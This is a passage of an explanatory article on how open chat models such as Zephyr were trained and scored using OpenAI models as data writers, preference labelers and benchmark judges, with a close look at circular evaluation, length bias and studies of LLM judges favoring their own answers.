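# When one model family writes, labels and judges the training data of open chat models

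## How open chat models were trained and scored in 2023 and 2024

An open chat model is a language model that anyone can download and run, trained to answer questions and follow instructions. University groups and small companies released many such models in 2023 and 2024. They usually started from a base model that a larger developer had published, such as Meta's LLaMA, and trained it further for a comparatively short time. Much of that training relied on OpenAI's commercial models. An OpenAI model might write the example answers, and GPT-4 might mark which of two answers was better. GPT-4 often graded the finished chat model too, so the grade came from the same model that had produced the training data, or from a closely related one.

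### From base model to chat model

A base model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this is a different goal from following a user's instructions. Given the prompt "how can i develop a habit of drawing daily", a base model may well continue with more questions, because many web pages follow one question with others like it. Even when it does answer, the answer can be poor. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked the base model LLaMA-13B for three examples of how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life, and all three were variations on "increasing the money supply".

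Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. Developers collect prompts with an example answer to each, then adjust the weights of the student, the open model in training, to make those answers more probable. For the drawing prompt, the example might be a short list of tips. After enough examples, the student answers new prompts in the same way. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write the examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 models whose training method later developers followed, and the SFT set covered about 13,000 prompts.

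The next stage uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt with the better one marked. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset in which GPT-4 instead scored four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Other developers then turned the scores into pairs. *Helpful or Safe?* notes that this step collapses four scores into one verdict. A copy of the resulting data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, contains the drawing prompt. The preferred answer offers strategies for building the habit, while the rejected one opens with "As an AI language model, I cannot personally".

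Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a way of training on such pairs. OpenAI had first trained a separate reward model to predict its contractors' choices, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss function, applied directly to the pairs, pursues the same objective:

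$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The student is π_θ, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. For each answer, the formula measures how much more likely the student is to produce it than the frozen copy is, then subtracts the rejected answer's value from the preferred answer's. The logistic function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as that number approaches 1. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the student near its starting point.

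When training starts, the student and the frozen copy are identical, so the difference is zero, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the answer with the drawing tips by 5 and lowers that of the answer with the disclaimer by 5, the difference with β at 0.1 is 1, σ gives 0.73 and the loss drops to 0.31. Pairs that the student still orders wrongly change its weights the most. The mark on the pair is the only information about quality in the formula, which does not itself measure truth or usefulness. If the marks lean toward long answers or a certain tone, the student will drift that way too.

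Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used that value of β for their open chat model. The paper includes the model's answers to a test question before and after DPO, an example the developers say they cherry-picked. The model has to work out how much a startup spends on software over two years if it spends $8,000 in the first and half as much in the second. After SFT alone, it answers $16,000. After DPO, it shows its working and correctly answers $12,000. When asked next what the startup will spend in the third year if it halves the amount again, the SFT version answers $8,000. The DPO version correctly answers $2,000, but then adds up the three years wrongly.

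### Why developers replaced people with a commercial model

Developers used models to write training data mainly to save money and time. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from 175 examples written by people and used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, to produce 52,000 more for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on them took three hours and cost less than $100. People still did the grading. Five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89.

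Labels and grades soon came from models too. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $300 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $12 per 1,000 for a pool of prompted OpenAI models. Collecting 10,000 human preference pairs cost them $3,000 once, and having people evaluate each new model cost another $242. UltraFeedback's scores yield 340,025 pairs, which would have cost about $100,000 at the crowdworkers' rate. The difference in speed was just as large. According to the PyPI page for *AlpacaEval*, a widely used benchmark, 1,000 judgments took people about ten hours and GPT-4 about 24 minutes.

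Cheap labels also produced gains in human evaluations. In AlpacaFarm, crowdworkers preferred the SFT model's answers to those of text-davinci-003 in 44% of comparisons. Further training raised that share to 50% with GPT-4's preferences and 55% with human preferences. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a pipeline that still uses a large language model instead of human annotators to reduce costs, and it still reports AlpacaEval scores.

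### How a model judges

Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with ten in each of eight categories, such as writing, math and roleplay. Each question has a fixed follow-up. For example, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 receives the conversation with instructions to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its view briefly, and then give a rating from 1 to 10. It rates each turn separately, and the final score is the mean of the 160 ratings. Tunstall and colleagues describe the same test as having 160 questions because they count each turn as a question.

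Such ratings pick up differences that older tests miss. LLaMA-7B scored 2.74 on MT-Bench as a base model and 5.95 after fine-tuning on about 3,000 conversations, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model "a style preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)". The words in parentheses are accurate only if GPT-4 and people prefer similar styles, which is an empirical question.

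AlpacaEval has a judge compare two answers to each prompt instead of rating each answer alone. Its 805 prompts come from five existing test sets. The judge sees the student's answer and a rival's in random order and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which it picks the student, with identical answers counting half. In version 1, the judge was GPT-4 and the rival was text-davinci-003. In January 2024, version 2 made GPT-4 Turbo, a newer and cheaper variant of GPT-4, both the judge and the rival. It also replaced the choice between the two answers with the probability that the judge assigns to each being better.

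| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Rival | none | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Result | mean rating, 1 to 10 | win rate | win rate |
| GPT-4's result | 8.99 | 95.3% | 23.6% |
| Alpaca 7B's result | 4.54 | 26.5% | 2.6% |

A win rate therefore means little without knowing the rival model and the judge. It also depends on the length of the student's answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 23%. To correct for length, they used a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the difficulty of the prompt and the difference in length between the two answers, then calculated the win rate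 with the length difference set to zero. With this correction, the same instructions moved the win rate only between 42% and 52%. AlpacaEval made the corrected figure its default in March 2024.

### What agreement with people establishes

GPT-4 became respected as a judge largely because of one result. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to MT-Bench questions, which produced about 3,000 votes. They defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges, such as GPT-4 and one of these people, reach the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%. In their abstract, Zheng and colleagues reported over 80% agreement, the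 same level as between humans.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 can tell a strong answer from a weak one. It is weaker evidence about comparisons between models of similar quality, which decide places on a leaderboard. Agreement came close to 100% when one model was far better than the other, but fell to about 70% when the two were nearly level. High agreement is also easier to reach than it sounds. AlpacaEval's maintainers compared several automatic judges with the majority vote of crowdworkers. Their GPT-4 judge matched the majority 69% of the time, a single crowdworker 66%, and a rule that always picks the longer answer 62%.

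A judge's average agreement with people can also hide a bias toward particular models, because it doesn't show which model the disagreements favor. Suppose people compare models A and B on 100 prompts and prefer each on 50, and a judge agrees with them on 85. If the other 15 verdicts are split at random, A and B still score about even. If all 15 go to A, A wins 65 to 35, and the judge's agreement with people is still 85%.

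AlpacaFarm found that its simulated judges, all of them prompted OpenAI models, ranked systems in nearly the same order as crowdworkers did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the win rates differed. GPT-4 beat text-davinci-003 in 79.0% of comparisons under the simulated judges and in 69.8% under people. The figures were 61.4% and 52.9% for ChatGPT, and 36.7% and 44.3% for the small SFT model. These gaps could reflect favoritism toward OpenAI's models. However, individual crowdworkers were less consistent than the simulated judges, and inconsistent votes pull every win rate toward 50%, which would also account for all three gaps. An early OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, did worse under the simulated judges than under people, which fits the inconsistency explanation but not favoritism. The base LLaMA model did better under the simulated judges, which fits neither explanation well. The comparison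 shows that win rates can be off by eight or nine points even when the ranking is nearly perfect, but it doesn't establish the cause of those errors.

The benchmarks' developers suspected from the start that model judges might be biased. Zheng and colleagues saw signs that GPT-4 favored its own answers but had too little data to confirm this. AlpacaEval's PyPI page warns that a judge may favor models fine-tuned on the judge model's outputs.

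Training and scoring an open chat model involves three roles. The writer produces the answers that the chat model learns to imitate, the labeler scores or ranks answers to make preference pairs, and the judge scores the finished chat model on a benchmark. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a name, methods and probably training data, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A recipe is circular when one model or family fills at least two of these roles.

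OpenAI faced a human version of this problem in 2022, because the contractors who wrote and ranked InstructGPT's training answers also rated the results. Ouyang and colleagues ran a preliminary check with raters who had produced none of the training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the contractors did. The corresponding check for an open chat model would need a judge from outside the family. Without one, if a single family wrote the examples, labeled the pairs and judged the outcome, it is unclear how much of a high score reflects better answers and how much reflects similarity to that family.

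## Which model wrote, labeled and judged in each recipe

Circularity can take three forms, because the same model family can fill any two of the three roles of writer, labeler and judge. A recipe may have only one of these overlaps, and each distorts something different.

If the same model writes the training data and judges the student, the student has learned its judge's phrasing, layout and usual answer length. If the judge gives higher scores to text like its own, the student's score will go up even if its answers are no better than another model's.

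If the labeler is also the judge, training and testing use the same standard, with the same mistakes. Suppose the labeler fails to penalize wrong arithmetic in well-organized answers. DPO then makes such answers more likely, and the same model fails to penalize the errors again when it grades the benchmark.

If the same model writes and labels the answers, the harm comes earlier, in the training data. A labeler that compares its own answers with other models' answers may choose its own too often, and the student will drift toward the labeler's style. Using a different judge afterwards doesn't change what the student has learned.

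Each overlap can involve one model or two models from the same family. For example, GPT-4 may grade a model trained on GPT-4's answers or one trained on GPT-3.5-turbo's. There is less reason to expect bias in the second case, since even models in the same family don't write identically.

Test leakage is a separate problem, in which benchmark questions turn up in the training data and the student can learn the answers in advance. It can be fixed with new questions, which don't remove circularity, but not with a new judge, which can only help when a grade is biased. UltraFeedback, the preference dataset behind Zephyr, has had both problems. Cui and colleagues searched it for runs of 13 words that also occur in three test sets, including AlpacaEval, and removed 48 items. However, they had deliberately used every question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, as a prompt. For this reason,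 *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the Tülu 2 chat models, leaves TruthfulQA out of comparisons with models trained on UltraFeedback. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the company unknowingly trained its own variant of Zephyr on those questions. Zephyr's paper also reports a TruthfulQA score, which leakage may have raised.

### Who wrote Zephyr's supervised data

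For Zephyr's supervised fine-tuning, Tunstall and colleagues used UltraChat, a set of dialogues that GPT-3.5-turbo had generated. A common account wrongly says that GPT-4 wrote these examples. The paper's notation may have encouraged the mistake, because it uses one symbol for both the "teacher" that writes examples and the one that scores preference data, and GPT-4 is the only teacher they name when describing the method.

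In *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) built UltraChat by having two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one as the user and one as the assistant. The 1,468,352 dialogues average about 1,470 tokens. ChatGPT also wrote most of the opening lines. For factual questions, it listed 30 broad topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then ten questions per subtopic and ten more based on each of those. Other dialogues began with a request for a piece of writing, or with a passage from the web and an instruction ChatGPT wrote for it. The copy playing the user tended to slip into the role of the assistant, so Ding and colleagues gave it prompts describing various user personalities. They also filtered out excessive thanks.

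A student model clearly picks up its writer's mannerisms along with its skills. Zephyr's developers first trained it on all of UltraChat, and the resulting model often got capital letters wrong and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalization in about 5% of the data and filtered out unhelpful answers, which left about 200,000 dialogues. They could only filter out habits they noticed and disliked, so any others that GPT-4 favored would have stayed in.

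The UltraChat paper had already used a circular test of its own. It trained LLaMA-13B on the dialogues to make UltraLLaMA, and ChatGPT, which had written the dialogues, judged the answers. GPT-4 wrote more than 300 of the test questions. UltraLLaMA scored 9.02 out of 10, compared with 8.96 for Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Favoritism toward ChatGPT's text can't easily explain that small gap, since both models were trained on such text. Favoritism might explain part of their lead over OpenAssistant, which was trained on conversations that people wrote and scored 8.47. But OpenAssistant also started from a different base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the writer.

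### What went into UltraFeedback

Zephyr's second training stage used UltraFeedback, which has 63,967 prompts. About 20,000 come from FLAN, a collection of language tasks, and another 20,000 from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. About 10,000 more come from UltraChat, so ChatGPT wrote some of the prompts in this stage too.

For each prompt, Cui and colleagues collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool included GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Google's Bard and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat. At least nine of the other models had learned from text written by OpenAI models: Alpaca, Vicuna, Falcon-40B-Instruct, MPT-30B-Chat, two sizes of UltraLM (trained on UltraChat) and three sizes of WizardLM. If every model had the same chance of selection, GPT-4 answered 24% of the prompts, at least one of the two OpenAI models answered 43%,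 and at least one OpenAI model or one of these nine answered more than 99%.

GPT-4 influenced these answers before it scored them. Each answering model received a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's request, describing the kind of answer to give. The researchers wrote one instruction by hand for each quality they wanted, and GPT-4 used each one as an example to write ten more. The handwritten instruction for helpfulness asks for content that is "positive, interesting, engaging, educational, and helpful".

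GPT-4 then rated all four answers to each prompt together, scoring one quality at a time from 1 to 5 and giving a reason for each rating. Separately, it critiqued each answer on its own, suggested improvements, and gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

In the UltraFeedback ratings that Cui and colleagues released, GPT-4's own answers have the highest average, at 4.50, followed by GPT-3.5-turbo at 4.48, WizardLM-70B at 4.15 and Bard at 4.12. GPT-4 was probably the best model in the pool, so its first place isn't a sign of bias. The near tie with GPT-3.5-turbo is more surprising, because GPT-4 leads it by 8.99 to 7.94 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 is also the judge. A 70B version of WizardLM scores 7.71 there, close behind GPT-3.5-turbo. The near tie could be because many of UltraFeedback's prompts are easy enough for both OpenAI models to earn top ratings, or because GPT-4 favors the writing style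 of its own model family, and the averages fit either explanation.

They also don't show how often GPT-4's answers became the preferred ones. Given the sampling, GPT-4 can have supplied the preferred answer for at most about 24% of the prompts, and the two OpenAI models together for at most about 43%.

To avoid rewarding style, Cui and colleagues chose models of different sizes and strengths within the same series, so that GPT-4 would see similar writing at several levels of quality. This couldn't work for OpenAI's own two models, because both were strong. It worked better for models that had learned from OpenAI's, since one of them, Alpaca, averaged only 2.98.

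GPT-4 didn't always rate its own answers highest, either. For a prompt in the dataset about the best time to take vitamin D, it rated its own short answer 4 for instruction-following, commenting that the answer could have been more detailed. It gave 5 to much longer answers from Llama 2 Chat and UltraLM-13B. The researchers picked out this single example, but it shows that a preference for detail can outweigh any preference GPT-4 has for its own text.

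An experiment in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) bears on whether GPT-4's answers or its labels had more influence. The researchers sorted UltraFeedback's answering models into three groups by average score, built a set of 10,000 prompts from each group's answers, and trained a Tülu 2 model on each set. Across a range of tests, the model averaged 57.3 with answers from the strongest group, 58.1 with the middle group and 57.5 with the weakest. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's choices between answers mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote them. If so, the overlap between labeler and judge deserves more attention at this stage than the presence of GPT-4's own text. The evidence is thin, though, because the model scored 56.8 before preference training, so none of the three sets helped much and there was little room for a difference between them.

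### How the scores became pairs

Tunstall and colleagues describe making a pair from each prompt's four answers by taking the one with the highest mean score as the preferred answer and picking the rejected one at random from the other three. They picked at random, rather than taking the lowest-scoring answer, because they wanted more variety and a harder training task.

Argilla, which makes tools for inspecting and labeling data, found that Zephyr's pairs actually relied on the overall score from GPT-4's critiques, not on the mean of the four ratings as described. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) also describes the highest overall score as the rule for this version of the dataset. Argilla discovered the difference while looking through answers with top scores, some of which had a score of 10 next to a highly negative critique. The company reported the error and traced it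 to about 2,000 examples.

Argilla then rebuilt the pairs from the mean ratings, and the preferred answer changed for about half of the prompts. The scoring error explains few of these changes because it affected only 2,000 examples, at most about 3% of the prompts. Most of the changes must come from ties or from GPT-4 ranking the same answers differently under the two procedures. GPT-4's preference therefore depends on how the researchers ask for it.

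Argilla trained Notus on the new pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model as Zephyr and changing nothing else. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench against Zephyr's 7.34, and 91.4% on AlpacaEval against 90.6%. Swapping half of the preferred answers barely changed the scores. Either the two sets of preferred answers were about equally good, or DPO mainly taught the model broad features that both sets shared, such as more detail.

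Zephyr contains all three overlaps, in different degrees. GPT-4 was both labeler and judge. Another model from its family wrote the supervised data, and some of the preference pairs GPT-4 labeled included its own text. The comparison model on AlpacaEval, text-davinci-003, was also from OpenAI. If GPT-4 favors text from its whole family, that bias would also have helped text-davinci-003, so its effect may have partly canceled out.

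Tunstall and colleagues named the use of GPT-4 as an evaluator as their main limitation, because it "is known to be biased towards models distilled from it" and also favors long answers that may be wrong. They didn't estimate how large either bias was. They reported results on four multiple-choice tests that need no judge, but noted that these don't directly measure conversation quality.

### Other recipes of the period

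Zephyr's arrangement was typical. Lambert (2024), who had worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, wrote in *Where 2024's "open GPT4" can't match OpenAI's* that most fine-tuning data derived from GPT-4 or a similar model such as Claude. The table gives the roles in eight recipes, including the judges that each model's developers used or cited at release.

| Model | Writer of the supervised data | Answers that the labeler scored | Labeler | Judge |
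|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | none | none | five people |
| UltraLLaMA | ChatGPT | none | none | ChatGPT |
| LLaMA-GPT4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, OPT-IML | GPT-4 | GPT-4, crowdworkers |
| UltraLM-13B-PPO | ChatGPT | UltraFeedback's 17 models, other sources | GPT-4, people | GPT-4, Claude-3, people |
| Zephyr-7B | GPT-3.5-turbo | UltraFeedback's 17 models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Notus 7B | GPT-3.5-turbo | UltraFeedback's 17 models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
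| Tülu 2+DPO | people, ChatGPT, GPT-4, others | UltraFeedback's 17 models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Starling-7B | inherited from OpenChat 3.5 | several models, including GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |

LLaMA-GPT4 is the clearest case of one model writing, labeling and judging. In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (2023), Peng, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 answer Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, which text-davinci-003 had originally answered, and trained LLaMA 7B on the new answers. GPT-4 also rated its own answers and those of two other models, and the researchers used these ratings to train a small reward model. GPT-4 then graded the finished chat model on 80 questions.

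The labels played a smaller part here than in Zephyr, because Peng and colleagues didn't use them to train the chat model. They had the chat model write five answers to each question and ranked them with the reward model. GPT-4's grades followed the same order, which they took as evidence that the ratings were valuable. But the reward model had learned to predict GPT-4's ratings, so this was largely a comparison of GPT-4 with itself. It confirms that the reward model had learned GPT-4's preferences, but doesn't show whether those preferences were right.

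Crowdworkers also compared answers to 252 instructions. For helpfulness, LLaMA-GPT4 won 54% of the votes and Alpaca 20%. Both models had learned from the same instructions, so this is good evidence that training on GPT-4's answers produced a more helpful model, not just one that GPT-4 rated higher. On honesty and harmlessness, most votes were ties, with Alpaca slightly ahead.

The crowdworkers rated LLaMA-GPT4 about as good as GPT-4, which wrote its training data, but GPT-4 rated its own answers clearly higher. That could be self-preference, or the crowdworkers could have missed errors that GPT-4 detected. The two evaluations also used different questions.

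Tülu 2's training data came from a more varied set of writers. Ivison and colleagues combined about 330,000 examples before filtering, some written by people. Roughly two-thirds came from datasets with answers by OpenAI models, including 114,000 from ShareGPT and at least 50,000 that GPT-4 wrote. They then followed Zephyr's DPO method, using UltraFeedback as the preference data. They fixed the AlpacaEval judge to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 because OpenAI could change the model behind the name "GPT-4" at any time.

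One of their comparisons hints that the writer of the training data affects the score. A 7B model trained only on ShareGPT won 72.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 64.5% for a model trained on their older mixture, which contained more text by people. Yet the ShareGPT model did slightly worse on average across all their tests, and much worse on grade-school math. This pattern could arise because GPT-4 favored its family's style, or because ShareGPT's open-ended conversations were better practice for AlpacaEval's prompts.

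In their DPO results, sharing a labeler and judge did not always produce higher grades. At 7B, DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 73.9% to 85.1% but left the MT-Bench score almost unchanged (6.30 before, 6.27 after). GPT-4 judged both benchmarks. At the larger sizes, both results improved.

Starling-7B started from OpenChat 3.5, an existing chat model, and used a different preference dataset called Nectar. According to The Decoder's *Starling 7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, Nectar has 183,000 prompts with seven answers each. Seven answers make 21 pairs, for 3.8 million comparisons in all. GPT-4 wrote some of the answers and ranked them. Zhu, Frick and colleagues report a score of 8.09 on MT-Bench in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*. Only GPT-4, which was the judge, and GPT-4 Turbo scored higher at the time.

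Cui and colleagues improved UltraLM-13B with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and human preferences. They went further than most in checking their own model, comparing GPT-4's verdicts on 266 pairs of answers with those of Anthropic's Claude-3 Sonnet and the majority vote of three students. Each pair set the new model against text-davinci-003 or GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 preferred the new model in 67% of comparisons, Claude-3 in 76% and the students in 64%.

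Claude-3 gave the new model a higher figure than GPT-4 did, which suggests that the two judges prefer similar answers and that GPT-4 was not unusually generous to a model trained on its labels. However, the rivals included OpenAI models, and favoritism toward them would have lowered GPT-4's figure. The students differed most from both judges on the UltraChat prompts, where they preferred the new model's answer 46% of the time and GPT-3.5-turbo's 34% of the time, with the rest ties. The corresponding figures were 61% and 22% for GPT-4, and 74% and 20% for Claude-3.

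## Self-preference: when a judge favors its own answers

Self-preference is the degree to which a judge favors its own answers beyond what their quality warrants. When Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to score models on MT-Bench, GPT-4 itself came first, which could reflect better answers, bias or both. To measure self-preference, researchers need separate evidence of quality, such as human votes, an answer key or verdicts from other models.

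Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, divide a judge's errors about its own answers into two kinds. They start with the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer over a rival's. From this they subtract Acc, the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is the better one. The result is the net bias, which they rewrite as:

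$$\text{Bias} = \underbrace{(1-\text{Acc})\cdot u}_{\text{unearned credit}} \;-\; \underbrace{\text{Acc}\cdot(1-r)}_{\text{unrecognized merit}}$$

Here u is how often the judge votes for itself when its own answer is worse, and r is how often it does so when its own answer is better.

In a hypothetical example, a judge's answer is better than its rival's on 70% of questions, and the judge votes for itself on 90% of these and 40% of the rest. It therefore votes for its own answer when the rival's is better on 12% of all questions (0.3 × 0.4), and fails to vote for its own answer when that is better on 7% (0.7 × 0.1). These errors partly cancel out, so the judge votes for itself 75% of the time when 70% would be right, a net bias of only 5 points.

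Even a positive net bias doesn't prove favoritism. Suppose a judge picks at random, and its own answers are better on only 30% of questions. It votes for itself half the time, so the formula gives a bias of 20 points, although the judge has no preference. If its answers were better on 70% of questions, picking at random would give minus 20 points. Mistakes count as self-preference only if the judge makes them more often about its own answers than about comparable answers by other models. The early studies didn't test for this.

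### The first tests

Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates of six models on MT-Bench under human judges and under model judges. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 judged than when people did, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when Claude-v1 judged. GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. But the judges also favored some other models, and the differences were small for the amount of data, so Zheng and colleagues couldn't determine whether models prefer their own answers. They added that a controlled test is hard because researchers can't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

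Neither gap is easy to interpret. GPT-4 was the strongest of the six models, so its gap could come from more consistent voting, as could the gaps in AlpacaFarm. When Zheng and colleagues showed Claude-v1 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, its verdicts were consistent for only 24% of them, compared with 65% for GPT-4. They counted contradictory verdicts as ties and left ties out of the win rates, so Claude-v1's 25% is probably based on relatively few votes.

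In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested self-preference on summaries of news articles. They took 1,000 articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model summarize the same articles. They then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person, without saying who wrote which, and asked it to pick the better one. In a separate test, they asked it to pick the one it had written. They ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities the model gave to its own summary, so a score of 0.5 means no preference.

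| Judge | Self-recognition, XSUM | Self-preference, XSUM | Self-recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Self-preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

GPT-4 stands out on both measures, but it may also have written the best summaries. Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings to rule this out. As indirect evidence of bias, they pointed out that the self-preference scores of two models judging each other add up to more than 1, so on some articles both models must have preferred their own summary. But the sum can also exceed 1 when one model is guessing, which weakens this evidence. Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of cases when the summaries swapped places, so it was close to guessing. If GPT-4 rightly preferred its own summaries to Llama 2's 80% of the time and Llama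 2 guessed, their scores would add up to 1.3 without any self-preference.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) also reports that GPT-4 had an especially high self-preference bias among eight judges, and attributes this to a general preference for familiar text. However, Panickssery and colleagues mention an earlier question-answering test in which GPT-4 showed less self-preference than GPT-3.5, the opposite of their own result.

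### Whether recognition causes preference

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. To test this, they used examples from 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 to tell its own summaries from others', then measured whether its self-preference changed too. As controls, they trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The table gives the results for copies trained and tested on CNN/DailyMail.

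| What GPT-3.5 learned to do | Self-recognition | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick its own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two scores rise and fall together. The effect of training GPT-3.5 to recognize its own summaries also carried over to the other dataset. After training on CNN/DailyMail, it scored 0.76 for recognition and 0.79 for preference on XSUM. Llama 2 was less consistent, and both of its scores on XSUM fell slightly after the same kind of training on XSUM.

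Panickssery and colleagues took the linear relationship between recognition and preference as support for their hypothesis, since it also held for the copies trained on control tasks. But the control tasks also suggest a simpler explanation. In every task, GPT-3.5 saw two summaries and had to answer "1" or "2". A copy that had learned to pick the longer summary may have kept doing so whatever the question. If GPT-3.5's own summaries were usually shorter, its recognition and preference scores would both drop to nearly the same low value, as they did. The copy trained on recognition may likewise have kept picking its own summary when the question was about quality. In that case, the experiment shows that a trained habit spreads from one question to another, and gives little evidence about why an untrained judge prefers its own text.

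The researchers ruled out the reverse explanation, that training had improved the summaries and so made them easier to recognize. Judges' average preference for the trained models' summaries over the original models' was 0.46, slightly below an even 0.5. The researchers acknowledged that their experiments couldn't fully establish the cause.

A judge on MT-Bench usually rates one answer at a time, which makes it harder for the judge to recognize its own answers. When Panickssery and colleagues showed GPT-4 a single summary and asked whether GPT-4 had written it, the model nearly always answered no, even when it had. It still gave a somewhat higher probability to "yes" for its own summaries, and its ratings showed signs of self-preference.

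### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Researchers can also test for self-preference by changing the label that names a summary's author and leaving the text alone. Panickssery and colleagues labeled each summary with its author's name, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the two names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it tended to pick whichever summary carried its name. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap lowered this preference only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.89. The labels had almost no effect on Llama 2 on either dataset.

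Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To keep the judges from recognizing anyone's writing style, they had each model choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, none of which the models had written. The judges then rated these selections from 1 to 7 for originality, dimensionality, coherence and how well they would make a story worth telling.

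In the label test, the researchers matched selections that a judge had rated about equally without labels, then described each one either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Selections labeled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those labeled as another model's averaged about 4.5. The true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Compared with the unlabeled ratings, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them.

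These labels named no company or model, which removes the effect of a model's reputation. Chae and colleagues describe such an effect in a test by Saraf and colleagues, where three commercial judges gave higher scores to blog posts labeled as Claude's and lower scores to posts labeled as Gemini's.

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval hide the models' names from the judge, so label effects can't explain much of a score. Zheng and colleagues' prompt for comparing two answers calls the models "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". An answer could still reveal its author, by naming OpenAI for example, but this is probably rare on ordinary prompts. If a judge favors its own answers on these benchmarks, the cause must mostly be the text of the answers.

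### When the judge's answer really is better

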